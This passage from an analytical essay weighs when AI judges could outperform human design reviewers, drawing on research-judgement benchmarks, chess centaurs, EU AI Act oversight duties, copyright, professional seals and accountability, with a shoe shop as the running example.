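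Both rates can be right for the same models. Suppose that doubling the number of experiments adds two points to a score. If a new model scores six points more than an old one with the same number of experiments, the old model would need eight times as many to match it. Efficiency can therefore rise quickly while results improve slowly. A shop that pays for live tests would benefit from needing fewer of them, but its customers would notice only how good the final page was. Forecasts of when machines will overtake reviewers can give very different dates from the same data, depending on which measure they use.

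The closest design equivalent to Sherburn's task is choosing which checkout pages to test on real visitors and learning from the sales. The trend looks quite different for reviewers who have to approve a page before anyone uses it, because they have no sales to learn from.

### Ninety-two pairs of research proposals

Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, which is unrelated to the designers' dataset of the same name, tests judgement without feedback. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 AI safety research proposals for *TASTE: Can AI Models Judge AI Safety Research Proposals?* Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them. Four researchers assessed each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner.

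The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. A model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred. The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, picked correctly 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would pick correctly 77% of the time.

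The labels needed this much filtering because they were very noisy. Before the discussions, researchers agreed about proposals for the same question only 53% of the time, hardly more than by chance. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% for strongly confident judgements, but there was still no clear agreement on the rest. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 23%, the two researchers had different expectations about what would work, which more careful reading would not resolve.

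The comparison with people is also less direct than it appears from the two percentages. A reader on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the researchers had talked to each other before settling on their answers, while the models had not. One author agreed that it might be fairer to say that models did worse than two researchers after a discussion. So the 77% doesn't measure how well a lone reviewer does on an ordinary pair.

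The test also used only 92 pairs, so each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger because the pairs reuse the same 50 proposals. If 19 models had each guessed independently at random, the best would have scored about 60% on average. Fable 5 probably wasn't just lucky, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, but the result is only weak evidence that it could judge the proposals at all.

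Baig and colleagues report in a summary of the paper that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Together with its overall score, this implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. That is the most worrying detail for design selection, because those pairs resemble three checkout pages for one brief.

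Eighteen is a small number, but a likely explanation is that the models gave too much weight to how neatly a proposal answered the question, although they and the researchers had both been told not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. A model judging checkout pages might similarly favour the page that follows the manager's brief most literally, even if another would serve the shop better.

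Newer models did not generally do better than older ones. The 19 models came out over about ten months. All except Fable 5 scored within the range expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of agents.

That is evidence against a large, rapid improvement in this kind of judgement, but it can't rule out a slow one. A benchmark would need more than a thousand pairs to reliably detect a rise of five percentage points.

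The researchers were assessing plans for work that nobody had done, partly by guessing how future AI systems would behave. In design, a judge has much more evidence, because it can click the buttons on a finished page and compare the page with thousands of others. The benchmark is therefore probably too pessimistic a guide for defects and craft. It may be a better guide for strategic fit, where the reviewer, like the researchers, is predicting distant effects that nobody may ever measure.

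### Sound work and important work

Other tests of research judgement suggest that models recognise sound work more reliably than important work. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) compared models' assessments of finance and accounting papers with the papers' later outcomes. The models' scores for correctness helped predict which papers the leading journals published, but their scores for originality and significance did not. Editors in finance say that importance decides which papers get published. GPT-5 showed the same pattern, though it is now more than a year old.

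In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared the newest models' ideas with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies than his, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a different measure and points the other way. It gave AI agents the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The agents matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. However, an agent could score badly on this test for a good idea that nobody published that year. Hall and Myers asked whether the models' work was better than an expert's, which is closer to what a company wants to know.

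If the same pattern holds in design, models will become reliable at judging the build quality of a checkout page some time before they can judge whether the shop should use it.

### Training a judge on past decisions

All these results come from general models with no specific training for the task. A specialised judge might improve much sooner. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models on records of which journals published which papers.

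The researchers sorted the journals in eight fields into four levels of prestige. They reduced each paper to a short pitch containing its question and theory, without the methods, results, authors or journal. The task was to identify the journal's level from the pitch, and a random guess among the four levels would be right 25% of the time. The test papers all appeared after June 2025, and none was in the training data.

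In management research, 48 journal editors and editorial board members attempted the same task as the models.

| Judge of management pitches | Correct level |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| 11 leading general models, average | 31.1% |
| Individual editors and board members, average | 36.2% |
| Best general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% |
| Editors' and board members' majority vote, leaving out ties | 41.6% |
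| Models trained on publication records | 55.0–59.2% |

The best trained model was also one of the smallest, with four billion parameters. It learned from 4,479 examples, and training a model of that size took about one hour on a single AI chip. In the other seven fields, the best trained model's accuracy ranged from 55% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

The general models' main problem was leniency. Six of the 11 never put a pitch in the lowest category, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of pitches in a single category. The models did much better when they only had to say which of two pitches came from the more prestigious journal. On this task, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time, and GPT-4.1 improved from 76% to 84.3% with training. Training therefore helped a lot with setting a standard, but less with choosing between two candidates. Choosing matters more for an agent that has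 to pick a winner, so the jump from 31% to 59% overstates how much training would improve selection.

These results don't show that the trained models judge quality better than editors. The correct answers were levels of prestige, and the models had learned from thousands of examples how prestige was distributed. Journals also accept papers partly for their methods and results, which neither the models nor the editors could see. The majority vote combined only about three opinions per pitch.

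Still, the study shows that a model can learn a standard that people apply but cannot write down. When Gong and colleagues trained a model to reason its way to an answer, it reached only 40.3%, well below the models that just learned from examples. That favours preference models over rubrics wherever a company has enough examples.

The trained models were also more confident when they were right. On the tenth of pitches where they were most confident, they were right 94.6% of the time on average. Gong and colleagues therefore suggest using them for triage, with people handling the uncertain cases. The shop could triage banners this way long before its judge was good enough to review them all.

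### What a design team would need to record

A design team would need a similar record of the brief, every serious candidate, the decision and, ideally, what happened afterwards. A folder of old versions is not enough, because it doesn't show whether someone rejected a version or the designer just improved it.

Some teams could build such a record quickly. If the shoe shop's manager reviews 60 banners a day, she makes 4,479 decisions in about 15 weeks. But if the shop makes ten decisions a year about its checkout page, reaching that number would take nearly 450 years. The shop could use decisions from other shops, which a company such as Shopify might be able to collect. But a judge trained on thousands of shops would learn what usually works, and relying on that was the problem with the countdown clock.

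Another advantage journals have over the shop is that their record combines the opinions of thousands of editors and referees, so much of the individual error averages out. A model trained on one manager's decisions would learn her mistakes along with her knowledge. That could be fine for predicting what the founder would accept, since her opinion is then the standard, but if the shop wants to sell more shoes, it should train the model on sales and complaints instead.

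The record also has to stay current. When Gong and colleagues trained a model only on papers from 2015 to 2020, it was 46.7% accurate on the newest management pitches, compared with 58.3% for one trained on recent papers. The model trained on older papers rated too many pitches as exceptional because standards had risen. Advertising fashions may well change faster than standards in management research. If the shop lets the judge replace its manager completely, it will stop recording the new decisions needed to keep the judge current, though sales figures might be able to take their place.

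### How long chess players could help

Chess is the best-known case of a machine overtaking human judgement. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. According to Nielsen, for about a decade after that, a grandmaster working with a computer was stronger than either alone. Such teams were called centaurs.

It is uncertain when people stopped being useful in teams with chess computers. Nielsen writes that a team called ZackS won a match in 2005 by always playing the computer's move. But in a 2010 essay, Kasparov wrote that the winners were two amateurs who ran three computers at once and were very good at directing them to examine particular positions. If he is right, people still contributed in 2005, through skill in running the machines rather than skill at chess.

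The best chess programs are rated about 3,550, and the best human players about 2,850. By the standard rating formula, a program with that lead should win about 98% of the points in a match. Yet Nielsen cites a 2024 analysis in which letting a grandmaster overrule the program lowered its win rate by only about 1%, presumably because grandmasters mostly intervene when two moves are nearly equal. A company could similarly keep a human reviewer without noticing that the reviewer makes its designs slightly worse.

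In medicine, the period when human review helped may have been much shorter. Nielsen reports that doctors could improve the answers of one OpenAI model, but not those of a model released some months later. OpenAI ran that evaluation itself and scored the answers against criteria written by doctors.

Both examples had an agreed standard. A chess program can play millions of games against itself and learn from every result, because the rules never change and winning is clearly defined. The shop's sales figures provide a similar standard for small changes to a checkout page, so human help may not last long there. The boots have no such standard, since the directors don't agree on what success would mean.

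### Forecasts that expect too little

An argument that AI will stay bad at something can quickly go out of date. In January 2026, Andy Hall tested whether AI could collect the data for an academic paper, analyse them and write up the results. Hall and Myers recount that this seemed a big deal at the time, but by November the same task felt almost trivial to Hall.

Old trends can mislead too. The trend from 2023 to 2025 implied that the leading models' efficiency at designing experiments would rise by a little over half in the nine months after December 2025. The pace Sherburn found for the period since then amounts to an eightfold rise over nine months.

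There is good reason to distrust a forecast that merely extends the last few years or assumes current weaknesses will persist. Nielsen's 2030 date sounds early, but that alone is not a reason to dismiss it.

But both surprises came in work whose results people can check, and they are much weaker evidence about judgements that nobody can check. Even in Sherburn's test, a forecast that extended the earlier trend in final scores would have been about right. On Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, a forecast of rapid progress during 2026 would have been too optimistic. The two surprises should therefore shorten the estimates most for defects, somewhat for choosing among options, and least for strategic fit.

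### When it could happen

A good automatic checker is probably already better than a busy manager at finding faults that a click or a written rule can expose. Most companies that build software with agents could have one by the end of 2027, provided that someone lists what the page must do, including for customers who use screen readers, and that the checker doesn't overlook the same faults as the generator. Reliable checking for visual flaws will take longer, perhaps until 2028, because models still have trouble marking exactly where a layout goes wrong. Training on examples of flawed pages has already helped a small model with this, so the date depends largely on whether anyone collects enough examples.

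**Choice among options.** Models can already throw out the clearly worse designs. For close choices in work that a company produces by the thousand, such as banners, a model trained to judge them could match a single reviewer during 2027. That standard isn't high, since the small judge trained on designers' votes was already nearly as accurate as another designer would be. The company needs a few thousand recorded decisions or test results and has to keep adding new ones. For a checkout page that changes ten times a year, 2028 to 2030 seems more likely, and only if judgement learned from other companies' pages carries over. There is no basis yet for estimating a date for general models without such training, because the evidence so far shows no upward trend.

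Nielsen's date of 2030 is possible for judging strategic fit if the important facts are on file, the owners have written down their priorities, and the model weighs unfashionable options fairly. The company would also need a way to check the model's verdicts, such as comparing them with decisions the founder made without seeing them. If the facts exist only in people's heads, the date depends less on better models than on whether agents learn to ask for them. No model can overtake the directors at judging fit while they still disagree about what the boots are for, because they haven't decided what a good fit would be.

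## Would people keep a review that no longer improves the design?

Suppose the shoe shop's directors have agreed on what the boots are for, and the shop's judge model now picks better pages than the manager by every measure they trust. The manager's review is then vestigial, meaning it still happens but no longer improves what the shop releases. The shop might keep it anyway because a law requires it, because someone has to answer for mistakes, because the founder considers the choice hers, or because customers want a person involved. Each of these reasons can justify giving people some role, but most don't require anyone to inspect every page.

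### What European law requires

The best-known legal duty of this kind is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies that make such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias.

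Even for these systems, Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every result, but someone must be able to step in. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement.

These duties have not started yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for systems used in certain sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards that companies need were late.

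Most design work will fall outside both groups. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* lists the sensitive areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democracy. A system that decides which of the shop's customers may pay in instalments would probably count because it assesses their creditworthiness, but the agent that designed the instalment button would not.

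The product route covers AI only if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside body's assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) counts AI that controls the closing of lift doors as a safety component, because a fault could injure someone, but not AI that recommends music in a toy. The draft also excludes reputational harm and purely financial loss from the relevant dangers. The founder objected to the countdown clock because it would damage the brand, so this law does not cover her reason for review.

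The draft describes a safety component as part of the product. An agent that draws a lift bracket is not part of the lift, so it seems to fall outside Article 14 even though a bad bracket could kill someone. Lift safety rules would still apply to the bracket, whether a person or an agent drew it.

Another part of the Act requires companies to disclose when AI wrote a text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This exception gives a news site a reason to review each article, but the rule doesn't cover an advertisement for boots.

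### Choosing a picture doesn't make it yours

A company might also keep a person in the process to own the copyright in its designs, but in the United States, approving a design doesn't secure it. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), AI output can have copyright only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements, and writing prompts is not enough. *Copyrightability of AI Outputs* (2025), a summary by the law firm Jones Day, explains that picking one output from several isn't enough either, because the Office doesn't regard selecting a single output as a creative act.

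Some people argued to the Copyright Office that choosing the output closest to one's own vision shows enough judgement to count as authorship, an idea known as "authorship by adoption". Schwabe's *Copyright Office Releases Second AI Report* explains that the Office was unconvinced by claims based on prompts because it sees prompts as instructions that convey ideas, and because the same prompt can produce many different outputs. Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence* quotes the Office's view that the result reflects "the user's acceptance of the AI system's interpretation", however often someone revises the prompt.

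The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* says that copyright still covers people's creative changes to AI output and their creative selection or arrangement of it. A designer who redraws part of a banner could own the changes, and someone who arranges 30 AI pictures into a catalogue could own the arrangement. A manager who just clicks "approve" on a single banner gains no copyright by doing so.

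A federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work must have a human author in the first instance to qualify for copyright, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Faegre Drinker, *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?*, 2026). The courts have not settled how much human direction is enough. Jason Allen, who won a Colorado art competition in 2022 with a picture he made using the image generator Midjourney, is suing the Copyright Office for refusing to register it.

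Allen argues that photographers get copyright even when chance affects their pictures. The government replies that his prompts gave ideas to a system that made its own expressive choices. The government also says he could have registered his own edits if he had disclaimed the AI-made parts, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*. The case was still undecided in July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). If Allen wins, a manager who directs an agent through dozens of revisions might gain a claim to the result, but one who only approves the last version probably would not.

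Copyright therefore gives the shop a reason to edit designs even when the machine is better than the designer. Her changes may make a picture worse but give the shop copyright in part of it. That could make sense for a cartoon character the shop plans to use for ten years, but hardly for a banner that runs for two weeks. Copyright matters less for a logo, since trade mark law can protect it regardless of who drew it.

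### The staircase needs an engineer

Suppose the shop opens a store in New York with an upper floor, and an agent designs the staircase. Here the law does require a person to be involved in the individual design. For most sizeable building work in the United States, a licensed engineer or architect has to sign and seal the plans. Professionals may generally seal only work they did themselves or that others did under their direct control, a standard engineers call "responsible charge".

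Under several states' rules for architects, reviewing and correcting plans after someone else has prepared them does not count as control, because the reviewer did not know the work in detail while it was under way. An architect who let an agent choose among 40 staircases and then inspected its choice might not meet this requirement, even if the staircase was excellent and her inspection was thorough.

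Engineers can lose their licences over designs they seal, as happened after two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981, killing 114 people. The steel fabricator had changed how rods held up the walkways, which doubled the load on a crucial joint. The engineering firm had approved the fabricator's drawings without calculating the new load. Missouri later revoked the licences of the two engineers it held responsible.

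Even if machines designed safer stairs than engineers do, rules requiring an engineer's seal would stay in force until lawmakers changed them. Lawmakers might be slow to do so, because people who use a staircase can't judge its safety themselves and want it approved by someone who could lose a licence if it were unsafe. But these rules exist to protect public safety, and that reason doesn't apply to most screens and advertisements, which don't need a seal today.

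### Someone to blame

When a page does harm, customers and directors want to know who is responsible. Nielsen expects some companies to keep people involved so that someone can be held responsible, even after those people stop improving the result. He calls such a person a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a failure she could not realistically have prevented. He compares the role to that of lift operators, whom buildings kept long after lifts could run themselves because passengers felt safer with a person at the controls.

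The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already described the same problem in her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the early blame fell on the operators who had believed the light.

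The shop's manager would be in a similar position if she had 54 seconds to review each of 400 banners and one of them made an illegal claim. The shop could truthfully say she had approved it. But she didn't choose the agent, the number of banners or how long she had to review them.

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, thinks such arrangements can be worse than useless. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people mostly can't do reliably. The promise of oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed algorithm, and shifts responsibility from the officials who chose the system to the staff who use it. Before an agency starts using an algorithm, Green would require it to justify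 using one at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works.

His examples are government decisions about people's lives, where the stakes are much higher than in most design work, but the reasoning still applies to the shop. Its directors might let an agent change prices and payment terms because "a person approves every page", when they would otherwise have refused. If her approval catches almost nothing, as with the people who approved Claude Code's commands one at a time, it has made the shop less safe by reassuring the directors.

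*Automation bias in the AI Act* raises a related objection to Article 14, which requires companies that provide high-risk AI to help users stay aware of automation bias. The paper argues that this focus on providers neglects the design and circumstances that cause the bias. Even if the manager knew about automation bias, she would still have only 54 seconds.

The reply to Green is that naming a responsible person changes what people do before anything goes wrong. Someone who will have to explain a failure has a reason to ask for tests, keep records and refuse a bad deadline. This is often true, but the size of the effect depends on how much the person controls. Suppose this person would face a penalty P for a failure, and taking more care lowers the chance of failure by d. Extra care then reduces her expected penalty by P × d, and she will take it if the extra effort is a smaller burden than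 that.

Say P is a lost bonus of £10,000. If the manager looks harder at the banners, the chance of a serious failure this year falls from 20% to 19%, so her extra care is worth £100 to her. The head of online sales could install an automatic check for illegal claims, which would lower the chance from 20% to 5%. The same penalty gives him a £1,500 reason to act. (The figures are invented.)

If the judge model already catches everything the manager would, her review adds nothing (d is zero), and no penalty can make it worthwhile for her to look more closely. A penalty might make her reject more good pages, since nobody punishes her for that. The shop should therefore hold accountable someone who can change the agent, the rubric, the checks and the volume of work. That person needs the power to stop a launch and enough information to know when to do so, but doesn't have to open every page.

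### Why being right is not enough

The founder might still want to approve the boot page because the aims it serves are hers to set. Even if the machine predicts sales and reputation better than she does, that doesn't settle whether she should decide. Similarly, a perfect prediction of an election would not make the vote unnecessary, because the vote gives the winner the right to govern.

The economist Joshua Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, offers a more practical reason why authority matters. He adapts a theory by Eric Van den Steen, who defines strategy as the smallest set of choices that best guides an organisation's other choices. In Gans's model, a project consists of several decisions, and each one contributes to revenue in two ways:

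Value of a decision = α (if it is the right choice for the market) + γ for each other decision that fits with it

Here α is what the company gains from getting this decision right on its own, and γ is what it gains when two decisions match. A page that presents the boots as a luxury is worth more if the photographs look luxurious and the call centre doesn't offer discounts. Other people make those decisions, and they may disagree with the strategist even when everyone has the same information. The strategist therefore has to be accurate and also get colleagues to follow, by convincing them or through formal control.

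Suppose the right page is worth 10 points, and matching the photographs and matching the call centre are worth 8 points each. The agent picks the right page 80% of the time and the founder 60%. When the agent announces a direction, each colleague follows it 40% of the time, because they doubt it. When the founder announces one, each colleague follows it 90% of the time.

| Who announces the direction | Expected value from the right page | Expected value from matching decisions | Total |
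|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 8 | 6.4 | 14.4 |
| The founder, using her own judgement | 6 | 14.4 | 20.4 |
| The founder, backing the agent's choice | 8 | 14.4 | 22.4 |

The founder is less accurate than the agent but gets better results, because people act on what she says. The shop does best, though, when she supports the agent's choice instead of substituting her own. Her support adds 8 points in the last row, even though she didn't judge the page better than the agent did.

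Formal control could have a similar effect. If the directors ordered colleagues to follow the agent, and compliance rose from 40% to 90%, the shop would gain the same 8 points. If the agent's record had already persuaded colleagues to follow it 85% of the time, the order would add only 0.8 points. Gans's main result is that control is worth most where people disagree, and that less of it is needed when an AI has a convincing record.

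In *AI as strategist*, an article for managers, Gans illustrates the problem with a *Star Trek* episode in which an android takes command of a starship. The android makes sound decisions but doesn't explain them, and the crew nearly mutinies. Gans would let AI set a retailer's daily prices, but leave brand positioning and company culture to people, with AI as an adviser. For some decisions between these extremes, he would let AI choose, subject to a human veto.

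He calls his model a thought experiment, and it assumes that AI does best where data are plentiful and people do best where the situation is new or ambiguous, so it doesn't show that people are better at brand decisions. His point about the need for agreement would still hold if AI got better at these decisions, but even that need could weaken as colleagues see the agent succeed. The agent's success would not weaken the founder's right to set the aims for her own shop, because that right never depended on her colleagues' doubts.

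### Could she approve the brief instead?

The right to set the aims doesn't obviously require anyone to approve every page. Owners often delegate. A founder doesn't approve every sentence her call centre staff say to customers, but they still speak under her authority because she hired them, told them what she wanted and can change their instructions.

The same brief can lead to many different designs, which is the problem the Copyright Office found with prompts. Almost any difference in expression matters for copyright, but only the differences the founder cares about affect her authority. If 20 different pages would satisfy the brief and she would be content with any of them, approving the brief was as good as approving the page. If she would reject three of them, the agent has been making some of her decisions for her, and the brief needs more work.

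Looking at a few varied pages would show the founder most of what the brief leaves out, but only if later pages raise the same questions. Van den Steen's theory helps to pick out the pages that she should still see for herself. He calls a choice strategic when the right answer is uncertain, when colleagues can rely on the company to stick to it, and when it strongly affects other choices. The first page for the £600 boots has all three features. Nobody yet knows how best to present the boots, the founder can make sure that her decision stands, and photographers, copywriters and other agents will follow the page as if it were part of their brief. The four-hundredth banner in the same style lacks the third feature, because nobody will use it as a guide.

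The founder therefore has good reason to look at a new logo, the first page for a new product or a template that thousands of pages will use, even if she will almost certainly accept the agent's recommendation. Colleagues who later ask why the page has no discount will also expect her to know. When work follows a direction she has already chosen, she can approve the brief and keep the power to intervene.

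### Customers who want a person involved

Some customers care how a company made something as well as how good it is. *The Handmade Effect* (Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer, 2015) found that people were keener to buy handmade gifts than machine-made ones for those they loved, but not for more distant acquaintances. They also paid more for handmade gifts when they wanted to express love than when they wanted the best performance for the money. The paper attributes this to people feeling that a handmade product contains the maker's love.

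A similar preference affects pictures. In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Bellaiche and colleagues showed people AI-made artworks but told them that a person had made some of them. People rated the ones labeled as human-made higher for beauty, meaning and worth. Since AI had made all of them, the difference came from what people believed about the pictures. This fits the Taboola advertisements, where AI pictures that looked human-made got more clicks than ones that looked artificial.

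Opinion about AI is mixed, though. Nielsen describes Andy Hall's analysis of 25,000 videos about AI posted on YouTube and TikTok in 2026. Videos that embraced AI outnumbered those that opposed it by about three to one. The most common objection, raised in 22% of the opposing videos, was to AI taking over art and creative work, and some of the people who raised it made a point of commissioning human artists. People who post videos aren't typical, and a complaint online doesn't show what someone will buy. Still, a shop with many illustrators among its customers would have a reason to hire an illustrator.

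None of this research measured whether customers value a person who only approves a design. The handmade effect depends on someone making the product, and a person who approves a design in a few seconds puts very little love into it. Advertising a picture as human-made because a manager chose it from 40 would be misleading. If customers want a person's work, the shop has to have someone help make the product.

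They may also find it easier to discover the truth. The AI Act requires companies that provide image and text generators to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. A marked picture is still artificial after a reviewer approves it. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the marking duty has applied since 2 December 2026 to certain generators that were on sale before August.

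Customers probably care much less about who designed a checkout page than about whether it works and whether someone will help if it doesn't. A shop could test this by truthfully telling half its visitors that a member of staff had checked the page, then comparing sales between the two halves. If sales were the same, customer preference would be a poor reason to pay for the check.

### Which designs a person would still have to see

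Once the machine judges better, the reasons that remain lead to quite different arrangements.

| Reason | Must a person deal with each output? | What satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Professional seals | Yes | A licensed person in charge while the design takes shape, not only at the end |
| EU oversight of high-risk AI | Usually no | Someone who understands the system and can override or stop it |
| US copyright | Only outputs the company wants to own | A creative contribution to the work, which approval alone doesn't provide |
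| Responsibility | No | A named person with control over the process |
| The owner's authority | Only outputs that set a direction | Her approval of those, and of the brief for the rest |
| Customers' wishes | Only products sold as human work | A person who really does some of the making |

Of these reasons, only professional sealing requires a person to be closely involved in every design it covers, and it requires more than review. Copyright and customers' wishes call for a person who makes things. Responsibility and most oversight duties call for a person who is accountable for the process. If a company gives that job to a reviewer who can't change the process, she becomes the "liability sponge", blamed for failures she couldn't prevent.

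The founder's authority is the best remaining reason to keep an ordinary review step, but it justifies reviewing only a few designs. At the shoe shop, she might review the first boot page, a new logo and a new checkout template, perhaps a dozen designs a year, while thousands of banners go out under a brief she has approved.
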